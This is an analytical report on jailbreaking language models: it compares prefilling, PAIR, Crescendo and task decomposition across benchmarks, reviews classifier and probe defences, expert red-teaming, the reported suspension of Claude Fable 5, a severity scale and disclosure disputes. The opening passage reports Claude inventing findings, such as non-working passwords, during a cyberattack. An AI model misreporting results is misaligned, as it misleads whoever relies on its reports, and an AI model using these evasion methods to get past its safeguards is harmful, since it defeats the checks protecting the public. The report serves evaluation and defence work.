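Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the attackers had to check its results. A test that only measures refusals would not detect this practical limit.

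Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* reports that outside experts doubted how independently the agent had worked. According to TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, some thought Anthropic had inflated the AI's role and played down the human contribution, perhaps as marketing. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how the group used Claude, so its estimate could miss work that people did elsewhere. These doubts are mainly about autonomy, though, and a less autonomous operation could still have got past Claude's refusals by dividing the work.

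Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually triggered detection, and it banned the accounts over ten days as it identified them. At its peak, the operation sent several requests per second. A slower attacker would be harder to detect.

### Which techniques have agent results

Task decomposition has the most direct evidence, from DecompBench. AgentHarm's forced tool calls resemble prefilling, but they don't let the attacker write the opening words of the response, so the success rates that Struppek and colleagues found with well-chosen prefills may not apply.

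AgentHarm and DecompBench do not test PAIR or Crescendo. AgentHarm uses a fixed template and a single user message. Kothamasu and colleagues also ran three agents on MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that spreads harmful tasks over several turns. Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate rose from 31.8% on the single-turn tasks to 44.7% on the multi-turn versions. Those turns come from a prepared transformation of the task, so the result doesn't show what an adaptive attack such as Crescendo could do.

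Testing an agent with PAIR on DecompBench's whole tasks would take about 56 days if every search used all 90 attempts. One pass takes about 15 hours because the tests have to run one after another. AgentHarm's public test set took about ten minutes per pass in 2024, so 90 attempts would take about 15 hours. AgentHarm's fixed checks could also serve as PAIR's judge, and they are harder to fool than a model reading the whole answer.

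Crescendo backtracks by deleting a refused message from the conversation, but this doesn't undo an email the agent has sent or a file it has changed. A tester can restore the environment too, which keeps the attempts comparable, but an attacker using a real company's systems usually couldn't. The test report should state which actions remained in effect after each backtrack.

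## Comparing results across the four techniques

The success rates in the earlier sections come from tests with different judges, request sets and attempt limits, so they don't show which technique is strongest. How the techniques work is easier to compare. The query counts below come from the main published tests, and an attacker could use more or fewer.

| | Prefilling | PAIR | Crescendo | Task decomposition |
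|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Control over the start of the answer, through open weights or an API that allows it | Black-box, with many fresh conversations | Black-box, with a conversation history | Black-box, sometimes with several accounts or models |
| Queries per request | 1 per opening, up to 115 in large tests | Up to 90 | Up to 10 per run, 100 over ten runs | About 3 to 12 |
| Who writes the prompts | A person or script, before the test | An attacker model | A person or an attacker model, turn by turn | A person or an attacker model, which may also combine the answers |
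| Does any single message look harmful? | Usually, because the request is stated openly | Often, though a pretext disguises it | Usually not, even at the end | Ideally not, though models refuse some subtasks |
| What fails | Refusal that depends on the first words of the answer | Refusal training that misses some rewordings | Safeguards that don't take the whole conversation into account | Safeguards that assess each request separately |
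| What a defender can observe | An answer that the caller has started, or nothing if the attacker runs the model privately | Many rewordings of one request, most of them refused | A conversation moving towards a forbidden subject, with refused turns in the logs | Related requests, if the provider can link them |

How much of an attempt one query covers depends on the technique. Each prefilled request or PAIR prompt is a complete attempt to get the forbidden content. The first question in a Crescendo conversation is harmless by design, and in task decomposition, completing one subtask shouldn't count as a success by itself. With 25 queries, a tester could make 25 PAIR attempts at the bakery's cake recipe but hold only two or three Crescendo conversations.

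### PAIR and Crescendo with nearly equal budgets

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared PAIR and Crescendo using the same requests and final judge. It also tested TAP, the branching version of PAIR, and PAP, which rewrites requests using persuasion strategies. The experiments covered more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models.

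Each attack had 24 or 25 queries for each of 50 HarmBench requests. PAIR used five streams of five rounds, and Crescendo used three conversations of eight rounds. A classifier not used in the attacks then judged every answer, and a request counted as a success if at least one answer was harmful. Many models refuse to write attacks, so the researchers first removed the refusal training from all 22 attacker models.

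TAP had the highest success rate overall, followed by PAIR, Crescendo and PAP. Crescendo and PAP did better on some of the more robust targets. One of the researchers, Paul Kassianik, also helped develop TAP, but the paper cites a separate comparison by Havaei and colleagues in which TAP clearly outperformed Crescendo.

Russinovich and colleagues had found the opposite, with Crescendo ahead of PAIR on both GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. Panfilov and colleagues attribute Crescendo's original success to its attacker model, GPT-4, which was more capable than most of theirs. The budget may also matter, because the original test allowed ten conversations per request instead of three, and a refused message uses up one of the eight rounds. The newer comparison also did not test Crescendo on closed models (those available only through a company's service). In that comparison, PAIR made better use of about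 25 queries on open-weight models, but this may not hold for larger budgets.

The same study varied the judge inside PAIR's loop while keeping the attacker model fixed. Changing the judge made almost no difference to the success rate over all 25 answers. A better judge helped only when the researchers counted just the top-ranked prompt, because it chose that prompt more accurately. These searches didn't stop at the first apparent success, so the result supports letting PAIR use its full budget and judging the answers afterwards.

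### The capability gap

More capable attacker models succeeded more often, and more capable targets were generally harder to jailbreak. Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law, and combined the two scores into a capability gap:

logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

capability gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

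Scores run from 0 to 1. The logit stretches both ends of this scale, so a rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts for much more than a rise from 0.20 to 0.30. The gap is zero when the models have equal scores and negative when the target has the higher score.

For each target, the researchers fitted a straight line between the capability gap and the logit of the attack success rate (ASR). The median line across targets was:

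logit(ASR) = 1.73 × capability gap − 0.79

Converting this back into percentages gives an S-shaped curve. If the attacker and target both score 0.62, the gap is zero and the predicted ASR is 31%. If only the attacker's score drops to 0.40, the gap is about −0.9 and the prediction falls to 9%. If only the target's score drops to 0.40, the prediction rises to 68%.

Two equally good techniques can have very different success rates if they are tested with different attacker models. The curve doesn't predict the result for PAIR or Crescendo specifically, because the researchers used the highest success rate that any attack achieved for each pair of models.

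A curve fitted to the Qwen2.5 family also closely matched results on closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. All of these target models scored higher than every attacker, so this test covers only the part of the curve where attacks rarely succeed.

Four older models, the three Llama 2 models and Llama 3 8B, resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that the models' safety training was responsible. Llama 2 is known for refusing harmless requests, and Llama 3 8B seems to have had training against attacks. Later Llama models returned to the general trend. Newer models may be more capable and also have more safety training, so the curve doesn't show that making a model more capable would by itself make it safer.

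Panfilov and colleagues also use the curve to forecast how often human red teamers will succeed, assuming that a person would score 0.898 on MMLU-Pro. By their formula, that person would succeed on 31% of requests against an equally capable model, 11% against a model that scores 0.95, and less than 1% against one that scores 0.99.

This forecast is much less certain than the curve. It treats a person as a language model with a particular test score, but the researchers acknowledge that people apply what they learn from one request to the next. Li and colleagues hired red teamers who did far better than automated attacks against the same defended models. The gap is also very sensitive to small differences when scores are near 1, so a few mislabelled test questions could change the prediction considerably.

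The curve is more immediately useful to a company that has already deployed a model, because new open-weight models give attackers better tools while the deployed model stays the same. An old PAIR result can therefore come to overstate the model's resistance to attack. Panfilov and colleagues recommend testing deployed systems again whenever a much stronger open-weight model appears. They also found that an attacking model's success was most closely related to its scores in subjects such as psychology, possibly because persuasion matters. That evidence is weak, because strong models tend to score well in every subject.

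### Two broader benchmarks

Chu, Liu and colleagues tested 17 attacks on nine models in *JailbreakRadar*, a paper for the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The attacks included PAIR and TAP but not prefilling, Crescendo or task decomposition. Chouldechova and colleagues criticised the study's request set and single-try baseline.

An attack that succeeds most often on undefended models can be the easiest to block. In tests by Chu and colleagues, LAA, which starts from a human-written template, succeeded on every request to DeepSeek-V3, but a filter called PromptGuard could reduce its success rate to zero. PAIR and TAP still succeeded on more than 15% of requests when the researchers deployed all eight of their defences. They suggest that attacks built from templates produce similar prompts, which filters can recognise, while PAIR's prompts vary more.

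The 15% figure may overstate the danger, because some of the answers that got past the defences may not have needed blocking.

Security Cube, the benchmark that Xu and colleagues presented at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, covers 13 attacks and ten models released from 2023 to 2025. It uses 200 HarmBench requests. GPT-4o is the main judge, and people settle its disagreements with a second judge. Each attack keeps its original settings, so the number of attempts allowed varies by attack.

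PAIR is the only one of the four techniques in these tests, but some of the other attacks are similar to the missing ones. ActorBreaker is a multi-turn attack, like Crescendo. LLM-Adaptive (also called LAA) is similar to prefilling because it tries to make the target open its answer with a word of agreement, but the target writes that word itself. DrAttack splits up the wording of a request and asks the target to put it back together, so the target receives the whole request, unlike in task decomposition.

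ActorBreaker succeeded on 61% of requests on average, LLM-Adaptive on 58%, PAIR on 50% and DrAttack on 26%. Success rates varied widely between target models. PAIR's rate ranged from 14% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 80% on Qwen3-235B. LLM-Adaptive's rate was above 90% on six models and at most 5% on the other four.

Security Cube also compares how well the same defences work against different attacks. The table shows the percentage of each attack's successes that a defence removed on two small open-weight models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B.

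| Defence | PAIR on Mistral | PAIR on Llama | ActorBreaker on Mistral | ActorBreaker on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden State Guard (checks the model's activations) | 96% | 97% | 32% | 46% |
| Circuit breakers | 47% | 76% | 63% | 24% |
| Llama Guard | 25% | 0% | 21% | 52% |
| Safety reminder in the system prompt | 15% | 78% | 15% | 62% |
| Aligner (rewrites the answer) | 12% | 15% | 65% | 2% |

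Hidden State Guard stopped nearly all PAIR jailbreaks but fewer than half of ActorBreaker's, so a good result against PAIR is weak evidence of how a defense will handle multi-turn attacks. The choice of model also matters, since circuit breakers worked better against PAIR on Llama but better against ActorBreaker on Mistral. Small differences in the table aren't reliable, because the paper gives two success rates for PAIR on undefended Mistral, 79.5% and 96.0%, for what appears to be the same test.

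Xu and colleagues also generated ten attack prompts with each method for each of 12 questions. PAIR had both successes and failures on nine questions, and ActorBreaker on four. A tester who runs PAIR once and fails has therefore learned little about that request. The researchers' stability score doesn't distinguish an attack that always works from one that always fails, because both are perfectly consistent.

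A common budget could also be set in tokens or time. On Llama 3 8B, PAIR used about 74,000 tokens per request and ActorBreaker about 82,000, counting both the target and any helper models, but ActorBreaker took three times as long (336 seconds, compared with 112 for PAIR).

### Two rates that cannot be compared

Both benchmarks report a success rate for PAIR on Llama 3 8B, and the rates differ by nine percentage points.

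| | Chu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR success rate | 46% | 37% |
| Requests | 160, based on companies' usage policies | 200, from HarmBench |
| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo, using three criteria | Mainly GPT-4o, scoring harmfulness |
| Attempt budget | Up to 50 changes to the prompt | PAIR's original settings, which allow up to 90 queries |

In Chu and colleagues' test, 39% of requests succeeded without an attack, and PAIR added only seven points, or about 11 requests. Their higher rate therefore doesn't show that they ran PAIR more effectively. Their budget was also smaller, which should have lowered their rate.

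The choice of requests could explain the whole difference. When Xu and colleagues repeated their test with a new set of requests, PAIR's success rate on the same model rose from 37% to 54%. In Panfilov and colleagues' tests of PAIR, every attacker model did better on ClearHarm than on HarmBench. ClearHarm is the set of mostly weapons-related requests that Struppek and colleagues used for prefilling. Even if both studies had used comparable requests and the same judge and budget, a nine-point difference could be due to chance, because the margin of error for samples of this size is about ten points.

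If the researchers saved all the model's answers, they could fix two of these problems without running the attacks again. They could apply one judge to both sets of answers and count only successes within the first 50. The difference in requests would require a new test, unless the two sets of requests overlap enough to compare results on the shared ones. That test should use the same version of Llama 3, system prompt and temperature, and give the unchanged requests as many tries as the attack.

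Testers comparing PAIR with Crescendo also have to choose whether to give both techniques the same number of queries, the same number of tokens or the same time. They can avoid relying on a single budget by reporting the success rate at several, such as after 10, 25 and 100 answers.

### Cisco's single-turn and multi-turn tests

In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested 15 closed models for Cisco, using 2,006 single-turn prompts per model and 6,986 multi-turn attacks in total. Cisco sells products that protect AI systems, so it has a commercial interest in showing that models are unsafe without them. The table shows some of the results.

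| Model | Single-turn success rate | Multi-turn success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Conley and Chang conclude that single-turn results don't reliably predict multi-turn results. The table supports this for Cisco's two tests, but it doesn't show how much difference the extra turns made. Nova Micro's multi-turn rate was less than half its single-turn rate. If the requests and prompts had been the same, the multi-turn rate could have been at least as high, because an attacker could have opened each conversation with a single-turn prompt that worked. The tests also use different categories, and the multi-turn set includes branded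 content and attempts to extract a hidden prompt. The gaps probably reflect these different requests and prompts as well as the number of turns.

Cisco's team chose some prompts because they had high success rates, so the results don't estimate how often ordinary attacks succeed. The report takes its verdicts from an existing dataset without describing the judge or its error rates. It calculates its margins of error as if every multi-turn attack were independent, although the average conversation contains about five attacks. If attacks in the same conversation tend to succeed or fail together, the true margins could be up to about twice as wide.

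The comparison between Grok's two settings is more convincing because the model and test were the same. Turning on reasoning halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks. A test report that names the model but not its settings could therefore be badly misleading.

Conley and Chang also compare five multi-turn attack strategies. Across all 15 models, Crescendo had the lowest success rate, at 20.0%, and role-play had the highest, at 29.9%. Under the strict conditions of *MT-JailBench*, however, Crescendo was one of the two strongest multi-turn attacks. Within each of Conley and Chang's strategies, success rates on the most and least vulnerable models differed by at least 79 percentage points, so the choice of target mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

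Cisco describes splitting a task across turns as one method attackers use. Within a single conversation, however, the target can read the earlier parts, so the results don't show how well a model resists task decomposition when it sees each subtask without the others.

### Which techniques can be ranked against each other

No published study appears to test all four techniques with the same judge and the same attempt budget. There is some evidence that directly compares the techniques in three of the six possible pairs.

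In tests by Zou and colleagues, prefilling succeeded far more often than PAIR on the ordinary Llama 3 8B, but this advantage disappeared on the version with circuit breakers.

For PAIR and Crescendo, the results of Russinovich and colleagues conflict with those of Panfilov and colleagues, and neither study justifies a general ranking.

Glukhov and colleagues compared PAIR and task decomposition by measuring information leakage from a filtered model, and found that decomposition extracted more. This doesn't show which technique has the higher ASR.

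The other three pairs lack a controlled comparison. Crescendo did far better against circuit breakers in the tests by Bullwinkel and colleagues than prefilling did in those by Zou and colleagues. That gap is a good reason to test both techniques in the same study, but it doesn't show which works better.

A fair test of all four techniques would need an open-weight target, so that prefilling is possible. It would also need requests that the attacker model can't fulfil alone. The judge would compare the original request with whatever the attacker has at the end, whether the target wrote it in one answer or the attacker assembled it from several.

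## Safeguards around deployed models and the severity of a jailbreak

For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic combines refusal training with safeguard classifiers, access controls, and after-the-fact monitoring for misuse. Security engineers call this defence in depth.

Extra safeguards help less when they miss the same attempts. Suppose the bakery's chatbot has three safeguards, each of which misses 10% of attempts to get the anniversary cake recipe. If the misses are independent, only 0.1% of attempts get past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If any disguise that gets past one safeguard gets past all three, 10% of attempts get through, the same as with a single safeguard.

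### What each layer can detect

The four techniques leave different evidence at each layer.

| Layer | Prefilling | PAIR | Crescendo | Task decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | An open request, but the answer starts after the usual point of refusal | A disguised request | A conversation that escalates in small steps | A harmless-looking subtask |
| Input classifier | An open request | A disguised request | The escalation, if it reads earlier messages | A harmless-looking subtask |
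| Output classifier | The forbidden content | The forbidden content | The forbidden content | A harmless-looking answer |
| Account monitoring | Repeated forbidden requests | Many rewordings of one request | Refused turns that remain in the logs | Related subtasks, if it can link them |

An output classifier has a fair chance of catching prefilling, PAIR and Crescendo, because all three end with the target model writing the forbidden content. Only a defence that links separate requests has much evidence for detecting task decomposition. The table assumes a hosted model.

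### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic introduced one of the best-documented classifier systems in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic generates artificial training examples from a "constitution", a written description of forbidden and permitted content, so it can adapt the classifiers to a new threat by changing the description and retraining them. In the 2025 system, one classifier checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model writes it.

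Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the 2025 system increased computation by 23% and refused 0.38% of real traffic. They also found that attackers could get past such a system by scattering a request through harmless text or having the model disguise its answer. Attacks of this kind made the model less capable. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another.

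Their new system starts with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. The probe costs almost nothing to run because the model has already computed them. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, which reads the answer together with the conversation that led to it. For those exchanges, the software combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

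The scores are logits, so a positive number means "probably harmful". If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −1, the final score is 0.65. Anthropic's threshold determines whether that score blocks the answer.

Human red teamers tested this system and three earlier designs, looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The table counts high-risk jailbreaks, which got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

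| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Red-team queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Relative computing cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier reading the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
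| Probe, then a larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The drop in compute is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first system's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and rewards for red teamers changed between some of the tests.

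In about 1,736 hours of attempts, no red teamer found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions. Red teamers in the programme had also found no such method for the two-classifier version in the third row, but experts outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for that version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

In a separate test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teaming, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded against a probe alone. Adding the larger classifier lowered the rate further. The probe's scores resembled an external classifier's less than two external classifiers' scores resembled each other, so the probe and classifier together came closer to the independent layers in the bakery example. But recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so these rates are probably lower than a determined attacker would achieve.

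Refusing 0.05% of traffic blocks about 500 exchanges in every million, most of them probably harmless. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, so a biologist may be refused far more often than the average user.

### FAR.AI's test of cheap attacks

Anthropic's figures come from its own red-teaming programme, which makes them hard to compare with figures for other companies' safeguards. For FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran the same attacks on models from four companies. They collected 67 components of known jailbreaks, such as fictional settings and claims of authority, which combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red teamer put together another 500.

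The test has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cybersecurity. Running every attack on every request would have cost too much, so the researchers used three stages:

1. Each attack tries eight requests in a domain and must succeed on at least half.
2. Those that pass try 24 new requests and must again succeed on at least half.
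3. The remaining attacks try all 72 requests.

An attack counts as a universal jailbreak if, in the last stage, it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Average cost per jailbreak found at random | Estimated cost for one attacker, excluding biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 |
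| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 | Over $14,200 |

For Grok and Gemini, the average cost is the total spent on the random search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found. The last column is an estimate of what one attacker would spend in a single domain to find a jailbreak and confirm that it works reliably. Near-identical jailbreaks count as partial duplicates in this estimate, which raises it. Both measures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

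The costs for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are statistical lower bounds. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, the true share of working attacks could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 100 million combinations would include 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The bound is also an expected cost, so a lucky attacker could spend less.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the paper doesn't support this. A jailbreak counted even if it worked in only one domain, and the random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models.

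Judge errors may partly explain the biology result. Three automated checks had to agree that an answer was harmful. Compared with human labels, they missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of failed attempts. At those rates, an attack would have to succeed on about 98% of requests to record 75%. In biology the checks missed 33% of real jailbreaks and flagged no failed attempts, so even a perfect attack would record only 67%. The actual error rates must vary between attacks, because ten expert attacks passed the biology threshold on the older Grok 4.3, but the threshold is still much stricter than it looks.

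Another reason the leaderboard gives a minimum estimate of each model's weaknesses is that it excludes attacks that adapt to the target's answers, which rules out PAIR and Crescendo. The researchers sent each attack as one user message, sometimes with fixed follow-ups, so the results don't show how well the models resist prefilling or task decomposition. Adam Gleave, who leads FAR.AI, says in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that this is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

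A model can also pass this test and still give some harmful answers. Franco's PAIR attacks succeeded on 4.70% of requests to Fable 5, far below the 75% needed for a universal jailbreak. The leaderboard checks whether answers are detailed and relevant but not whether they are correct. Timm and colleagues cite newer research suggesting that the jailbreak tax disappears as models become more capable.

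FAR.AI plans to add new models as companies release them, but its July edition predates GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI describes Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own tests and outside tests it arranged. F5, which sells security products, ranks Grok 4.7 above Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. F5's method differs from FAR.AI's, so its ranking doesn't show that Grok's developer has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found.

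### Expert testing by the UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives skilled red teamers time to develop new attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about his team's work there, Davies defines a universal jailbreak as a repeatable way to get harmful, accurate help across many interactions. His team had found one for every model it tested.

The time this took had risen sharply, from about ten minutes for one model to more than seven hours for another released six months later. Davies calls time a rough measure. In this comparison, the ten minutes include little research because the team broke the first model with a public attack it already knew. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reports the same trend across several generations of models, from minutes to several hours.

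Resistance also varied by subject within a single model. Jailbreaking it took about five hours for biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. Davies attributes the difference to companies' investment in safeguards for particular subjects, including separate classifiers. A company's report on biological safeguards can therefore be accurate even if users can quickly get the same model to produce other forbidden content.

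More capable models were only slightly more resistant to attack in a public competition that the institute ran with the company Gray Swan AI. Panfilov and colleagues had found a stronger relationship between capability and resistance using automated attackers.

The institute has since broken newer models. According to The Decoder, the institute spent six hours developing a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in the test, including agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

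Penligent, a security company, reports that the institute found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing up to launch, some within hours. The testers had grey-box access, meaning more information about the system than an ordinary user gets. Forkast adds that the jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol worked on long agent tasks, including finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Both accounts are second-hand and give too little detail to judge how easily an outsider could repeat the attacks.

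### Why the two sets of results are compatible

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, while the institute reportedly found universal jailbreaks of both. FAR.AI sampled fixed combinations of mostly public techniques, whereas the institute's experts could study a system's safeguards and invent an attack specific to it.

A jailbreak can therefore cost less than $14,200. If an expert's time cost $200 an hour, six hours would cost $1,200. That estimate leaves out the expert's years of experience and special access, which most attackers don't have. A company worried about casual misuse can learn a lot from the leaderboard, but one worried about a well-funded group also needs expert tests.

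Timing may also matter, because OpenAI says it fixes reported jailbreaks and then retests them. FAR.AI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in the week of 13 July, after its launch, so some jailbreaks that the institute found earlier may no longer have worked. OpenAI also spent more than 700,000 hours of GPU time on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. That effort would be most likely to remove the kinds of weakness that another automated search could find.

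### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a reported jailbreak led the US government to restrict a model already on sale. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Mythos 5, which uses the same underlying model with fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. On 12 June, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

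The government cited national security. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the letter gave no specific details, but the company understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed the safeguards and got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

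Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 has the same underlying model, and its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. A reported bypass therefore raised concern about what else it might unlock.

Anthropic argued that this bypass had unlocked very little. In its tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. It said that if every company had to recall a product over one narrow jailbreak, new releases would essentially stop. It also said that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a clear legal process based on technical evidence.

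Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that the examples in Amazon's report gave attackers little new. It doesn't establish the technique's limits, because that would require tests on vulnerabilities that only the strongest models can find. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability to find such vulnerabilities, but the company had a strong commercial interest in ending the suspension.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered both the old and new safeguards extremely strong. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* also reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards first, and describes the fix as a single filter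 aimed at one technique. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In that statement, he didn't say whether officials had come to accept Anthropic's view of the original jailbreak.

The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests. Even before the suspension, Fable 5's classifiers deliberately blocked a range of probably harmless requests, which Anthropic calls a safety margin, to catch more of the dangerous ones. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had recently joined Anthropic, called the launch safeguards "a little too trigger-happy", Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic later adjusted its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests.

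The severity of a jailbreak depends partly on the safety margin. If an attacker gets past the classifier but receives only an answer that Anthropic would ideally have allowed, the safeguard has failed without much harm. Anthropic classifies the Amazon technique this way. An attack success rate that counts every blocked request as equally harmful would not show this difference.

### Four criteria for severity

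After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Four scores determine the level:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available.
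- **Breadth** is how many different harmful tasks it works on.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill someone needs to turn the known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scale is for cyberattacks, but the bakery can illustrate the reasoning. In the narrow case below, a tester gets the chatbot to reveal the icing recipe for the anniversary cake, while in the universal case, one message gets it to reveal every secret recipe.

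| Criterion | Narrow case | Universal case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Low: a good pastry chef could work out the icing by tasting it | High: even experts have failed to reproduce the recipes |
| Breadth | None: the technique works only for this icing | High: it works for every recipe |
| Ease of weaponization | Low: it takes skilled prompting and many retries | High: it works on the first try |
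| Discoverability | None: the tester has told only the bakery | High: the message is on a public forum |

The narrow case would rank near the bottom and the universal case at or near the top. If the bakery had already printed the icing recipe in a leaflet, the capability gain would be zero. Under Anthropic's rules, scoring then stops at CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

Capability gain depends on what other tools can do at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software vulnerability. A jailbreak that found it in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A tester therefore has to record the date of the score and the tools used for comparison.

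A drawback of adding up the scores is that keeping a jailbreak secret could lower its total, even though a leak could quickly reverse that. In the universal case, discoverability would have fallen to zero if the tester had kept the message secret. The draft partly allows for this by letting reviewers raise the final level above the calculated one, for example if no quick fix exists, but they may not lower it.

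Anthropic also based its case against the export controls on capability gain. If its comparisons with other models are right, Amazon's examples would score at or near zero. A company scoring its own product has a reason to choose comparisons that favor it, so someone independent should check them. This doesn't make the criterion wrong, and task decomposition tests use the same idea when they measure uplift over the attacker's own model.

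ASR is not one of the four scores, but a high ASR across varied tasks is evidence of breadth, and the attempt budget gives some indication of ease. A PAIR attack that needs 90 automated queries may still require little human effort, so testers should record human time separately from the number of queries.

### The dispute over disclosure

A severity scale is useful only if researchers can report what they find, and *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that they often can't do so safely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support the new severity scale and want other developers to help extend it to other dangerous subjects. But they object that companies usually grade reports themselves, often by unpublished rules, and have an incentive to understate how serious a jailbreak is.

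Barton-Cooper and Gleave's other main complaint is about non-disclosure agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic pay researchers who find jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants may not publish their findings without permission, even after a fix. It's also unclear whether participants may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that publishing a working jailbreak before a fix could help attackers, so they propose a limited period of secrecy, with exceptions for governments and other affected developers.

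Anthropic's newer programme for Fable 5 jailbreaks is close to that proposal. Anyone can submit a report without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish it at a time coordinated with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. But the programme covers only cybersecurity jailbreaks and doesn't pay for reports.

Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, and directs users to the feedback tools in its products. Barton-Cooper says he emailed xAI in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

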